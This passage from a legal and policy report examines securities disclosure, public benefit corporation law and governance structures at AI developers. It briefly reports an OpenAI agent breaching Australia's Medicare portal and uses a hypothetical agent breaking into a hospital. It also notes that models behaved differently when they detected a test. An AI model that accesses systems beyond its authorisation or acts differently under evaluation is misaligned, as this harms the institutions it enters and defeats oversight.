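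| Total | 6,480 | 480 | 2,014,660 |

The developer has 480 holders of record for this purpose, less than a quarter of the threshold, although about two million people have money in it. It could add 1,519 more funds or rich individuals and still not have to file anything. The main risk of crossing the threshold is that staff sell their shares to hundreds of separate buyers, each of whom would count. Start-ups usually guard against this by requiring company consent to any sale and by arranging for a few large funds to buy from many employees at once.

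The Information (2024) reported that smaller investors were eager to buy shares in OpenAI and its rivals, often through special purpose vehicles, which are companies or partnerships set up to hold one investment. If a company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using a form of ownership mainly to get round the reporting rules, it must count the people behind it. But most funds exist for other reasons, so this exception would rarely apply to them.

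It is harder for a company to leave the SEC's reporting system than to stay out of it. Once a company has registered its shares, it must generally fall below 300 holders of record before it can stop reporting, according to the SEC's *Suspending Reporting Obligations* (2024). Twitter fell below that threshold in 2022, when Elon Musk bought out all its public shareholders.

### Why companies can stay private longer

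Before 2012 the imaginary developer would have had to report. According to the SEC, the threshold was then 500 holders of record of any kind, including staff who held shares. Facebook told investors in January 2011 that it expected to pass 500 holders that year and would have to start reporting by April 2012. It listed in May 2012, a month after the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act raised the threshold and excluded staff shares from the count.

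A company also needs a way to raise money without a registered offering, and it usually uses Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D, which lets it raise any amount from any number of accredited investors. The company sends the SEC a short notice that names its directors and states the amount, but it doesn't have to publish accounts or describe its risks. The JOBS Act allowed companies to advertise these offerings if they take reasonable steps to check that every buyer is accredited. Companies and funds raised nearly $2.4 trillion under Regulation D in 2025, compared with $588 billion in 2009.

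Economists disagree about how much these exemptions explain the fall in the number of US-listed companies, from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, blames the cost of being a public company. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), give more weight to the supply of private money, which grew after Congress loosened the rules for private offerings and funds in 1996. Their account fits AI developers better, because a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately has little need to list, even if the rules for public companies are light.

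The SEC has further widened access to private companies since 2025. In March 2025 its staff accepted that companies could usually verify that an individual buyer is accredited by requiring a minimum investment of $200,000. That August they dropped a 15% limit on how much some funds open to ordinary savers could put into private funds. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta 2025), written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, warned that such changes expose people saving for retirement to new risks and help OpenAI stay private.

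On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting advisers to funds open to the public charge more performance fees, which could encourage them to offer private investments. It also asked whether people should qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a credential such as an accountant's licence. Atkins presented this as giving individuals access to investments already open to the rich, with protection against fraud.

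These changes could give many more people a stake in AI developers without bringing any developer closer to the reporting threshold. A fund counts as one holder however many savers it has. An accountant who becomes accredited counts only towards the limit of 2,000, and no longer towards the limit of 500. The SEC's other proposals would give companies more reason to list, because they would lighten the duties of newly listed companies and so make listing cheaper. Both sets of changes would reduce what the public learns from a company of a given size.

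### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June 2026 because it expected the news to leak. It said a listing might take a while, since there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. Friar had already described the company as "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. She also saw advantages in listing, including a larger pool of capital and the credibility that comes from outside scrutiny.

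Altman gave a more specific reason in September, when he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Ma reports him saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that it had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability.

This reasoning is plausible, but the law does not require OpenAI to be private to act that way. It is a public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation, and it could keep both features after listing. But it would face more pressure from investors. If it paused a model, its share price would fall the same day, and shareholders might sue over anything it had said about its plans.

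OpenAI may also have had financial reasons for the delay. *The New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, and that a major consideration was how poorly SpaceX's shares had traded after their debut. By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Safety and a weak market could both have led OpenAI to wait, and it is unclear from its statements which mattered more.

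A private company also has investors to please, and staying private did not protect OpenAI's board from people with a financial interest in growth. When investors pressed the board to take Altman back in 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees also threatened to leave, according to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

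### What still applies to a private developer

Securities fraud law is the strongest of the remaining rules. Prosecutors alleged that the shopping app Nate's true automation rate was effectively zero and that its founder, Albert Saniger, hid this from most of his staff. The company ran out of money in January 2023, more than two years before the authorities brought charges, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

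The trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, illustrates whom this law protects. Theranos gave patients unreliable test results. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients. Prosecutors had charged both under general fraud statutes, which were easier to apply to investors because Holmes had dealt with them directly.

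Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Private Company Lies* (2020) that large private companies get too little scrutiny for fraud. Their shares have no market price to fall when a lie comes out, few analysts or short sellers study them, and investors who lose money often prefer to keep quiet. She called for more public enforcement. Such enforcement would make private developers more honest with those who fund them, and it might expose some dangerous products, as the Theranos investigation did.

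SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward.

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under the same rule. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The complainants were concerned about safety, since employees may be the only people outside management who know about a dangerous test result.

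The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. An engineer could use it to report that the developer sold shares while lying about the break-in, but it would not protect the engineer for calling the hospital.

Shareholders also have rights under state law. They can sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty, as shareholders in listed companies can. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, may inspect certain company records. Employees with a few shares have this right too, although some start-ups make them waive it. Separately, a company that issues more than $10 million of unregistered securities to staff in a year must give those staff its accounts and a description of the risks. In 2018, the SEC fined Credit Karma, then a private company, $160,000 for failing to do so.

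Large investors usually rely on contracts. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms typically take preferred shares, which come with board seats and vetoes over major decisions. Through the board they can replace senior managers, approve budgets and push for a sale. An investor could use these powers to insist on safety tests or prompt notice of any security breach. But Pollman, in *Startup Governance* (2019), found that investors, founders and employees often have conflicting interests, and that investors on a board are also there to look after their own funds. When many investors compete to join a funding round, as they have for AI developers, they have little bargaining power to demand safety conditions.

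The public can see and use very little of this.

| Rule or right | What the public can see | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on securities fraud | Court filings, once someone sues | Authorities and deceived investors |
| Ban on gagging whistleblowers | SEC penalties | The SEC, after a tip from anyone |
| Notice of a private offering | The sum raised and the directors' names | Nobody, beyond reading it |
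| Fiduciary duties | Court filings, once someone sues | Shareholders |
| Inspection of records | Usually nothing | Shareholders |
| Accounts for staff with shares | Nothing | Staff who receive them |
| Investors' contracts | The company's charter, but rarely the side agreements | The investors who signed them |

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident at OpenAI closely resembles the hospital case. In June, one of the company's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

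None of the rules in the table required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Fraud law could have applied if OpenAI had sold shares that summer while assuring buyers that its agents had never entered an outside system. Silence alone would probably not have been enough, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. Any remedy would have gone to the investors.

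A stock market listing might have made a small difference. If OpenAI had been a reporting company, its quarterly report in August might have included a vague sentence about such breaches, roughly a month before the government heard anything. The SEC's cyber rule would probably have helped no more than it did in the hospital case.

Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the records to give notice of a breach. This works well when the organisation can detect the intruder, but badly when the intruder is an AI system and only its developer knows about the breach. A statute requiring the developer to report would work better in that situation, whether or not the developer is publicly traded.

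### Counting owners or measuring size

Several American proposals would require more private companies to report to the SEC. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the SEC to count the true owners of shares instead of the names on a company's shareholder list. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, also objects that some companies have far more owners than the 2,000 on record, including pension plans that invest through private equity funds. The SEC had such a change on its agenda under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, but never proposed it.

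Under this approach, the imaginary developer would have more than two million holders and would have to report immediately. The company would first need a way to identify the investors in the funds that hold its shares, and it could become a reporting company because a mutual fund it did not control had attracted more investors. A more serious problem for AI is that the number of owners has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer owned by its founder and ten sovereign wealth funds would still be exempt.

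A trigger based on size would avoid that. In September 2022 Senator Jack Reed and two other Democrats introduced the Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act. It would have covered private companies that had either a valuation of $700 million, excluding shares held by insiders, or at least 5,000 employees and $5 billion in revenue (Congressional Record, 2022). Its supporters pointed out that large private companies do not have to obtain audited accounts. The bill died in the Senate after a committee hearing (LegiScan, *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act*, 2022).

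The valuation test would cover every leading private developer in the United States, but slowly. A company would have 18 months to register after the end of the financial year in which it first passed a threshold, according to Flook, in *Senate Bill Would Force Large Private Companies to Register with SEC*. xAI reached a valuation of $24 billion in May 2024. If it first qualified that year, it could have waited until mid-2026 to register. By then it had trained several generations of models and SpaceX was listing anyway. Size is also an imperfect measure of risk. The bill would have covered a large private supermarket chain but could have missed a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

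### What Britain and the European Union require

Britain has long required private companies to publish accounts. Every limited company files them at Companies House, the public register. A large company must also publish a report on its strategy and main risks. If it has more than 2,000 employees, or revenue above £200 million and assets above £2 billion, it must describe its corporate governance too. These rules apply to subsidiaries such as Google DeepMind's British company. Its 2020 accounts showed a profit of £43.8 million on revenue of £826 million, nearly all of which came from other parts of Alphabet. Alphabet itself did not publish such figures for the laboratory.

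EU countries have similar rules. OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, had its 2024 accounts audited and filed an abridged version under Irish company law. So OpenAI already publishes some accounts without being listed on a stock exchange, though they cover only that subsidiary and not the laboratories in San Francisco.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was to cover all large companies, listed or not. Its "double materiality" standard requires a company to report any matter that significantly affects its finances, people or the environment. This addresses the main weakness of American disclosure, because a developer might have to report harm to the hospital's patients even if the harm cost the developer nothing.

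In early 2026 the EU limited the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue, which exempted most of the companies it originally covered. Non-European groups must still report, starting with the 2028 financial year, if they earn more than €450 million in the EU and have a large enough subsidiary or branch there. The largest American developers may well qualify. Even then, the directive's standards don't cover tests of dangerous capabilities, and an annual report would reach the hospital much too late. Lawmakers could still use the directive's definition of what matters in a faster reporting rule.

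### Disclosure for people who are not investors

In *Regulating Unicorns* (2016), Jennifer Fan, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, made an early case for more disclosure by "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. She argued that they had become too important to the economy for the law to treat them like small firms, and that their employees and other investors often knew little about what they owned. This is a good reason to protect employees whose savings are in their employer's shares, but a weaker reason to protect a hospital that owns no shares.

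The objection to using such rules for public safety is that investors and the public need different information, and the public needs it sooner. An investor wants to know whether a break-in will reduce profits and can wait for the next report, but a hospital needs to know the same day which system the agent entered. Publishing those details could help criminals exploit the weakness before the hospital repaired it. The SEC's staff are also experts in accounts and markets, with no special skill in judging whether a model is safe.

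Financial reports could still help safety regulators indirectly. They would show whether a developer was short of cash, and so perhaps tempted to release a model early. They might also show how much it depended on one customer or supplier. But a regulator could demand this information in confidence without making the developer a reporting company.

In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), the business law scholar Ann Lipton observes that workers, journalists, competitors and regulators have always used the reports that companies write for shareholders, but that the law justifies those reports by investors' needs alone. These other audiences therefore lose information whenever a company stays private or the SEC relaxes a rule. Lipton proposes a separate disclosure system for them, which would apply to large companies whether or not they sell shares to the public. Such a system could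 require AI developers to report test results and incidents without anyone having to argue that the information matters to shareholders.

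## Public benefit corporations

A company that becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) stays subject to securities law and stock exchange rules. Anthropic was already a PBC when it registered its shares with the SEC and listed them on Nasdaq. OpenAI, also a PBC, files no public reports, but neither would an ordinary private company in its position. PBC status changes which interests directors must weigh and who can sue them over the result.

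Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are now publicly traded or plan to be soon. Most other states have a similar form called the benefit corporation. *An Empirical Study of PBCs* treats the two as alike in the main respect, since both require the board to consider social aims as well as profit.

### What the Delaware statute requires

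Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code, 361 to 368. Section 361 applies the rest of Delaware company law to a PBC except where these rules differ, so its board still owes the duty of oversight from *Caremark* and *Marchand*. Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost anything qualifies, because a public benefit is any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders.

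Section 365 requires the board to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected and the chosen public benefit. It does not rank or weight the three, so a board may put safety far ahead of revenue in one decision and far behind it in the next.

The same section protects directors from most of the consequences. They owe no duty to outsiders merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Under what lawyers call a safe harbour, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make directors interested, so a director with $1 billion of stock can still count as disinterested when voting to release a model that will raise the share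 price.

Directors who get the balance wrong are also unlikely to be held personally liable. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance does not act in bad faith or disloyally, so the charter can excuse the failure as it can excuse carelessness. Directors therefore face less personal risk for neglecting the public benefit than they do under *Caremark* for knowingly ignoring warnings.

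Section 366 requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it to, and the statement needs no audit or outside verification, as the law firm guide Cooley GO points out.

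Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its shares to drop that status. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the headings from that year's code, shows that section 363 then covered the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The section now only prevents certain mergers with nonprofits. Dropping the status follows the ordinary rule for charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

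Founders who hold 50.1% of a PBC's votes can now carry that vote alone. Under the old rule, they would have needed about another sixth of the votes. Anthropic's founders hold a similar share on general matters, but the board would have to propose the change, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

### Who could sue a trillion-dollar company

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 sets a minimum stake. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

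A PBC worth $1 trillion might have 10 billion identical shares worth $100 each. The plaintiffs would need 200 million shares, worth $20 billion, before listing but only 20,000 shares afterwards, a minimum stake 10,000 times smaller.

| Who wants to sue | Stake | Before listing | After listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign wealth fund | $25 billion (2.5%) | Yes | Yes |
| Venture capital fund | $5 billion (0.5%) | Only with holders of another $15 billion | Yes |
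| Early engineer | $3 million (0.0003%) | Only with holders of nearly $20 billion | Yes |
| Small investor | $10,000 (0.000001%) | Only with holders of nearly $20 billion | With 199 investors of the same size |
| Hospital that the company's agent broke into | None | No | No |

Listing therefore makes a PBC's public purpose easier for smaller shareholders to enforce, an effect it does not have at an ordinary company. Once a PBC is listed, a safety charity with a few million dollars could buy enough shares to bring a case. It would have to buy them before the board made the disputed decision, because a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares at that time. Without a listing, the 2% threshold at OpenAI would be about $17 billion at its June valuation. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own more than that, but almost no employee could come close.

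The threshold applies only to claims about the balance. A shareholder with a single share can still bring an oversight claim or sue over a director's conflict of interest, subject to the usual rules.

### The first court ruling

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash balance its lenders required. Two funds that owned about a quarter of its shares and $109 million of its debt offered a rescue loan in return for the right to convert their debt into shares at a steep discount, which would raise their stake to about 85%.

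A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers, and approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price.

Under the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict the requirement to balance three interests. It left open whether judges should still examine such a sale more closely than a routine decision, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). The court read the safe harbour's "sound judgment" test to mean that a deal fails only if the company gets essentially nothing from it. The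 shareholders lost because they did not try to show this and had accepted that the committee was disinterested.

The remaining question was whether the directors had informed themselves. The court required the shareholders to allege failures on all three interests, but their complaint dealt only with price. Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the complaint used the phrase "public benefit" once, to describe the type of company. The firm thinks the court's reasoning might let directors defend themselves by showing they had considered any one of the three interests.

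If later courts accept that reading, a board that studied only the price would be as well protected as one that studied the danger to the public, and the duty to balance would mean very little. Courts may not go that far, since these plaintiffs had ignored two of the interests. But in the first case to test the balancing duty, the court protected directors from shareholders who wanted more money, and nobody argued for the students.

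### Refusing an offer and rushing a release

Suppose a rival offers $1.4 trillion for the trillion-dollar developer. The rival has a record of releasing models after little testing, and the directors believe it would quickly release a model they have held back as too dangerous.

An ordinary Delaware board can sometimes refuse a high offer. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, block a bid because they reasonably believed the company was worth more. A year earlier the court had struck down a defence that the founders of the website craigslist had adopted to preserve its public-service culture, because that aim did not serve shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary board therefore needs a reason based on shareholder value to refuse an offer, and in Gadinis's account of the Twitter sale, the directors had none.

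A PBC board can refuse a rival's takeover offer on the ground that the sale would endanger the public. It would obtain a valuation, commission a report on what the rival would probably do with the models, and record how it weighed the price against the danger. A shareholder who sued would have to overcome the safe harbour. Some lawyers call this defence a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile bids. Shareholders can still elect new directors who will accept the money, so the board can refuse only while the people who choose its members tolerate it.

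Suppose the same developer's safety team asks for three more months to test a new model, and the delay would cost $10 billion in revenue. The directors read the team's report, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model on schedule. The large shareholders who could sue have gained from the decision, and the people the model may harm have no claim against the directors.

A safety charity with enough shares might still sue the hurried board in the second case. The directors would reply that they had read the report, had no conflict beyond their own shares, and feared losing customers to a less careful competitor. That would very probably be enough to protect them under the same safe harbour that protects the cautious board in the first case.

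### A benefit corporation and the hospital

If the developer whose agent broke into the hospital is a PBC, the hospital is plainly among those materially affected by its conduct, so the directors must weigh the hospital's interests in their own right when they decide whether to tell it. In an ordinary company, those interests matter mainly because harming them could hurt the company. A manager who wants to warn the hospital has a better argument at a PBC, and directors who ignore the hospital entirely may find it harder to claim that they made an informed decision.

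But the directors may still decide to say nothing. The hospital cannot enforce the balancing duty, and shareholders who might enforce it probably do not know about the break-in. The statement on the public benefit could be almost two years away, and it would go to shareholders. The statute doesn't require staff to report the incident to the board, so whether the board hears of it still depends on the general duty of oversight.

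Anthropic and OpenAI were both unlisted PBCs in the summer of 2026, but they behaved very differently over that year's incidents. Anthropic publicly disclosed its models' break-ins, while Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only months afterwards. The cases also differ in many other ways.

### How xAI dropped its status

xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), printed from the state's online business register on 14 April 2023, lists X.AI Corp. as a domestic corporation formed on 9 March. The company became a benefit corporation that April. Its registered purpose was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", according to the Future of Life Institute.

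The new status came with duties that Delaware does not impose. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to assess its effect on society and the environment every year and publish a report on it. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Nevada, unlike Delaware, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission. Even if that is right, a company can end its exposure to such suits by giving up the status.

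xAI did so in May 2024 and made no announcement. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its own founding mission. Outsiders learned of the change in 2025, when reporters found it in records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. Until then even specialists were out of date, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of AI companies still listed xAI as a benefit corporation.

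The records were public throughout, but someone had to think to check them. A listed company could not have given up its public benefit status so quietly, because it would have had to describe the proposal in the documents it sends to shareholders before a vote. Securities law gives outsiders a modest benefit here, but xAI, as a private company, did not have to make that disclosure.

### Whether companies publish their reports

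Many states require benefit corporations to publish a yearly report, but researchers have found that many companies do not comply. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), a law review article based on hand-collected data, described a "noncompliance problem" and criticised the reporting requirements as weak. Later evidence on some 1,500 benefit corporations showed that most had no published report and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports had usually cared about social responsibility before they became benefit corporations, or held a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies on their social performance.

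Most of these firms were small, and a frontier developer with hundreds of lawyers is much less likely to forget a filing. Delaware requires companies to give the statement only to their shareholders, so a company that doesn't publish a report is not in breach.

A report can also comply with the law and contain almost no useful information. Nonprofit Quarterly cites one from Cape Commons Brewing Co., which began describing its benefit to society by saying that its overall purpose was to brew beer. California requires its benefit corporations to measure themselves against a third party's standard, but it doesn't require anyone to audit or certify the result. An AI developer could report how many scientists use its models and leave out the tests that went badly.

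Listed PBCs differ widely in how firmly their charters commit them to a public benefit. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compared the charters of all 19 current and former listed PBCs, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses, with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBC charters contained several provisions that strengthened the commitment, some contained none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience tended to have stronger charters. This suggests that some weak charters reflect inexperience more than bad faith, although companies that want strong charters may also seek out experienced law firms.

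### A label or a freedom

Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein, law professors at the University of Minnesota, think the public benefit corporation (PBC) form does very little on its own. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), they argue that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, none of which would do much to stop a company that uses public benefit as a pretext for profit. When reports suggested that OpenAI might become a PBC free of its nonprofit's control, McDonnell and Rozenshtein called the status a "fig leaf". They had more hope for arrangements that change who elects the directors, such as Anthropic's trust.

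Delaware's attorney general negotiated at length over OpenAI's restructuring and won a commitment to a governance structure that puts safety and security first, according to Delaware News (2025). That leverage came from the state's authority over charities, since OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, and the public benefit corporation statute would not have provided it.

Defenders reply that the form was never meant for enforcement by outsiders. They argue that it removes the main legal threat to a careful board, which comes from the company's own shareholders. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, three partners at Wilson Sonsini, make this case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. They welcome the "significant protection and flexibility" that the MPower ruling gives to boards that act on an informed and disinterested basis. Their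 firm advised Anthropic on its share offering, so they aren't neutral, but they describe the ruling accurately.

The public benefit form gives directors some added freedom, but less than it seems to, because Delaware courts already let ordinary boards take costly precautions if they can connect them to the company's long-term interests. An AI developer's board can usually make that connection easily, since a disaster would ruin the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have this leeway. The form makes its clearest legal difference when a company is for sale, or when a board wants to admit that a precaution will cost shareholders money they will never recover.

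A public benefit corporation's stated purpose may matter more outside court. Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, and investors knew about it when they bought shares, whereas Google's "Don't Be Evil" appeared in its 2004 prospectus without any legal force, as Ortutay notes. A chief executive can point to the charter when a large shareholder complains about a delay.

Anthropic's prospectus gives an example of such a choice. *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Gadinis's article for Fortune, quotes the founders' letter, in which they describe how the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This is the company's own account in a document meant to sell shares, and Anthropic was still private when it made the decision. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay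 that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She doubts that the company's guardrails would survive strong competition from Chinese models with fewer of them.

Gadinis takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He thinks Anthropic's governance can protect its promise of safety but cannot fulfil it, because somebody still has to find failures and report them. Directors cannot weigh a failure against other interests if they never hear about it. Insiders at Enron and FTX knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test.

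### Proposed repairs

The simplest reform would make the reports public. New York requires a benefit corporation to send shareholders a report within 120 days of the end of each financial year and to post its latest report on any website it has (Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1708*). The report must also name anyone who owns 5% or more of the shares. Delaware could copy this with a short amendment, and any Delaware PBC can already adopt public reporting in its charter or bylaws.

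*Rising to Their Full Potential* (Horton, 2019) argues for better disclosure by benefit corporations, with a role for the SEC. Horton answers several objections, including the burden on the SEC, the cost to companies and the difficulty of measuring social results. The measurement problem is the most serious for AI because, while lenders can count the students they finance, there is no agreed measure of progress towards "the long-term benefit of humanity". Public reports would be more useful if the law specified some of their contents, such as incidents that affected outsiders and decisions to release a model against the advice of safety staff.

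An independent audit of the stated benefit would make it harder for a company to publish invented or selective figures. Delaware already allows a charter to require third-party certification. But as long as the board writes the standards, an auditor can confirm only that the company met its own goals. For example, a developer that promised to publish ten safety papers could pass the audit even if its AI agents were breaking into hospital computer systems.

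Wider standing would address enforcement directly. Delaware could apply the $2 million threshold to unlisted PBCs, which would let many OpenAI employees bring a claim. It could also let the attorney general sue, or people whom the company's conduct seriously harms. Each step would bring more cases, including some from competitors and from investors seeking a settlement, and judges would have to decide how much testing a model needs. Wider standing would also achieve little unless the safe harbour changed, because more plaintiffs would sue and lose. A company that wants a stricter duty can already adopt one, because the statute allows its charter to treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty.

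McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that governments reward good structures with lighter regulation or a preference in public contracts, and perhaps appoint one or a few directors themselves. They acknowledge that an impressive structure could reassure regulators so much that they oversee a developer less than they should.

Companies choose the form and can give it up, which is a difficulty for all these repairs. If Delaware makes the duties heavier, some developers will leave the form, as xAI did, and others will never adopt it. Restoring the two-thirds vote would slow an exit but would not lead more companies to adopt the form. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* urges regulators to hold back for a related reason, namely that listed PBCs are still working out how to use the form.

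Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making the structure compulsory through a new type of Delaware company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". It would have one board for management and another for technical oversight, on the German model. AI systems would have to pass mandatory gates during development, and statute would make the company's safety obligations enforceable. This would give a safety team's objection legal force, which the balancing duty does not. But a developer could avoid a Delaware rule by incorporating in another state, as xAI did in Nevada and its present parent did in Texas. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to apply the obligations to any developer of powerful models, wherever it is incorporated.

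## Foundations, trusts and founder shares at OpenAI and Anthropic

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect them, so investors who dislike a cautious board can replace it with a less cautious one. OpenAI responded by giving power over its board to a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic by giving it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body has private owners. Before it went public, Anthropic also gave its founders a single share that carries most of the general votes.

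OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and needed a way to take investors' money without giving up the charity's control. Anthropic, by contrast, had investors from the start and created its trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

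### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and staff. Investors could buy a right to the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, but the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and no investor could vote on the board's members. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion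 but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

A board can therefore have complete legal control of a company and still lose a dispute, if the staff can leave together and a partner owns the computers. The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a foundation can enforce safety, because the directors gave the public almost no explanation and had not prepared the staff or investors. A board that could point to a dangerous test result might have kept more support, although employees waiting to sell their shares would still have had a reason to object.

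### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring that closed on 28 October 2025 removed the cap on investors' profits but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

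The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, not its 26% stake. Those shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a set of undertakings. The most important one changes the directors' duty. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the cost to shareholders. This rule is much stricter than anything in Delaware's PBC statute.

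The foundation's safety and security committee helps enforce the rule. It can require extra safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own standards would allow. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company board's meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

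The arrangement's main weakness is that largely the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation will seldom overrule the company's board. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a company director, and the foundation had a year to find a second. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. At the June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its 26% stake is worth about $220 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion that it could otherwise give away.

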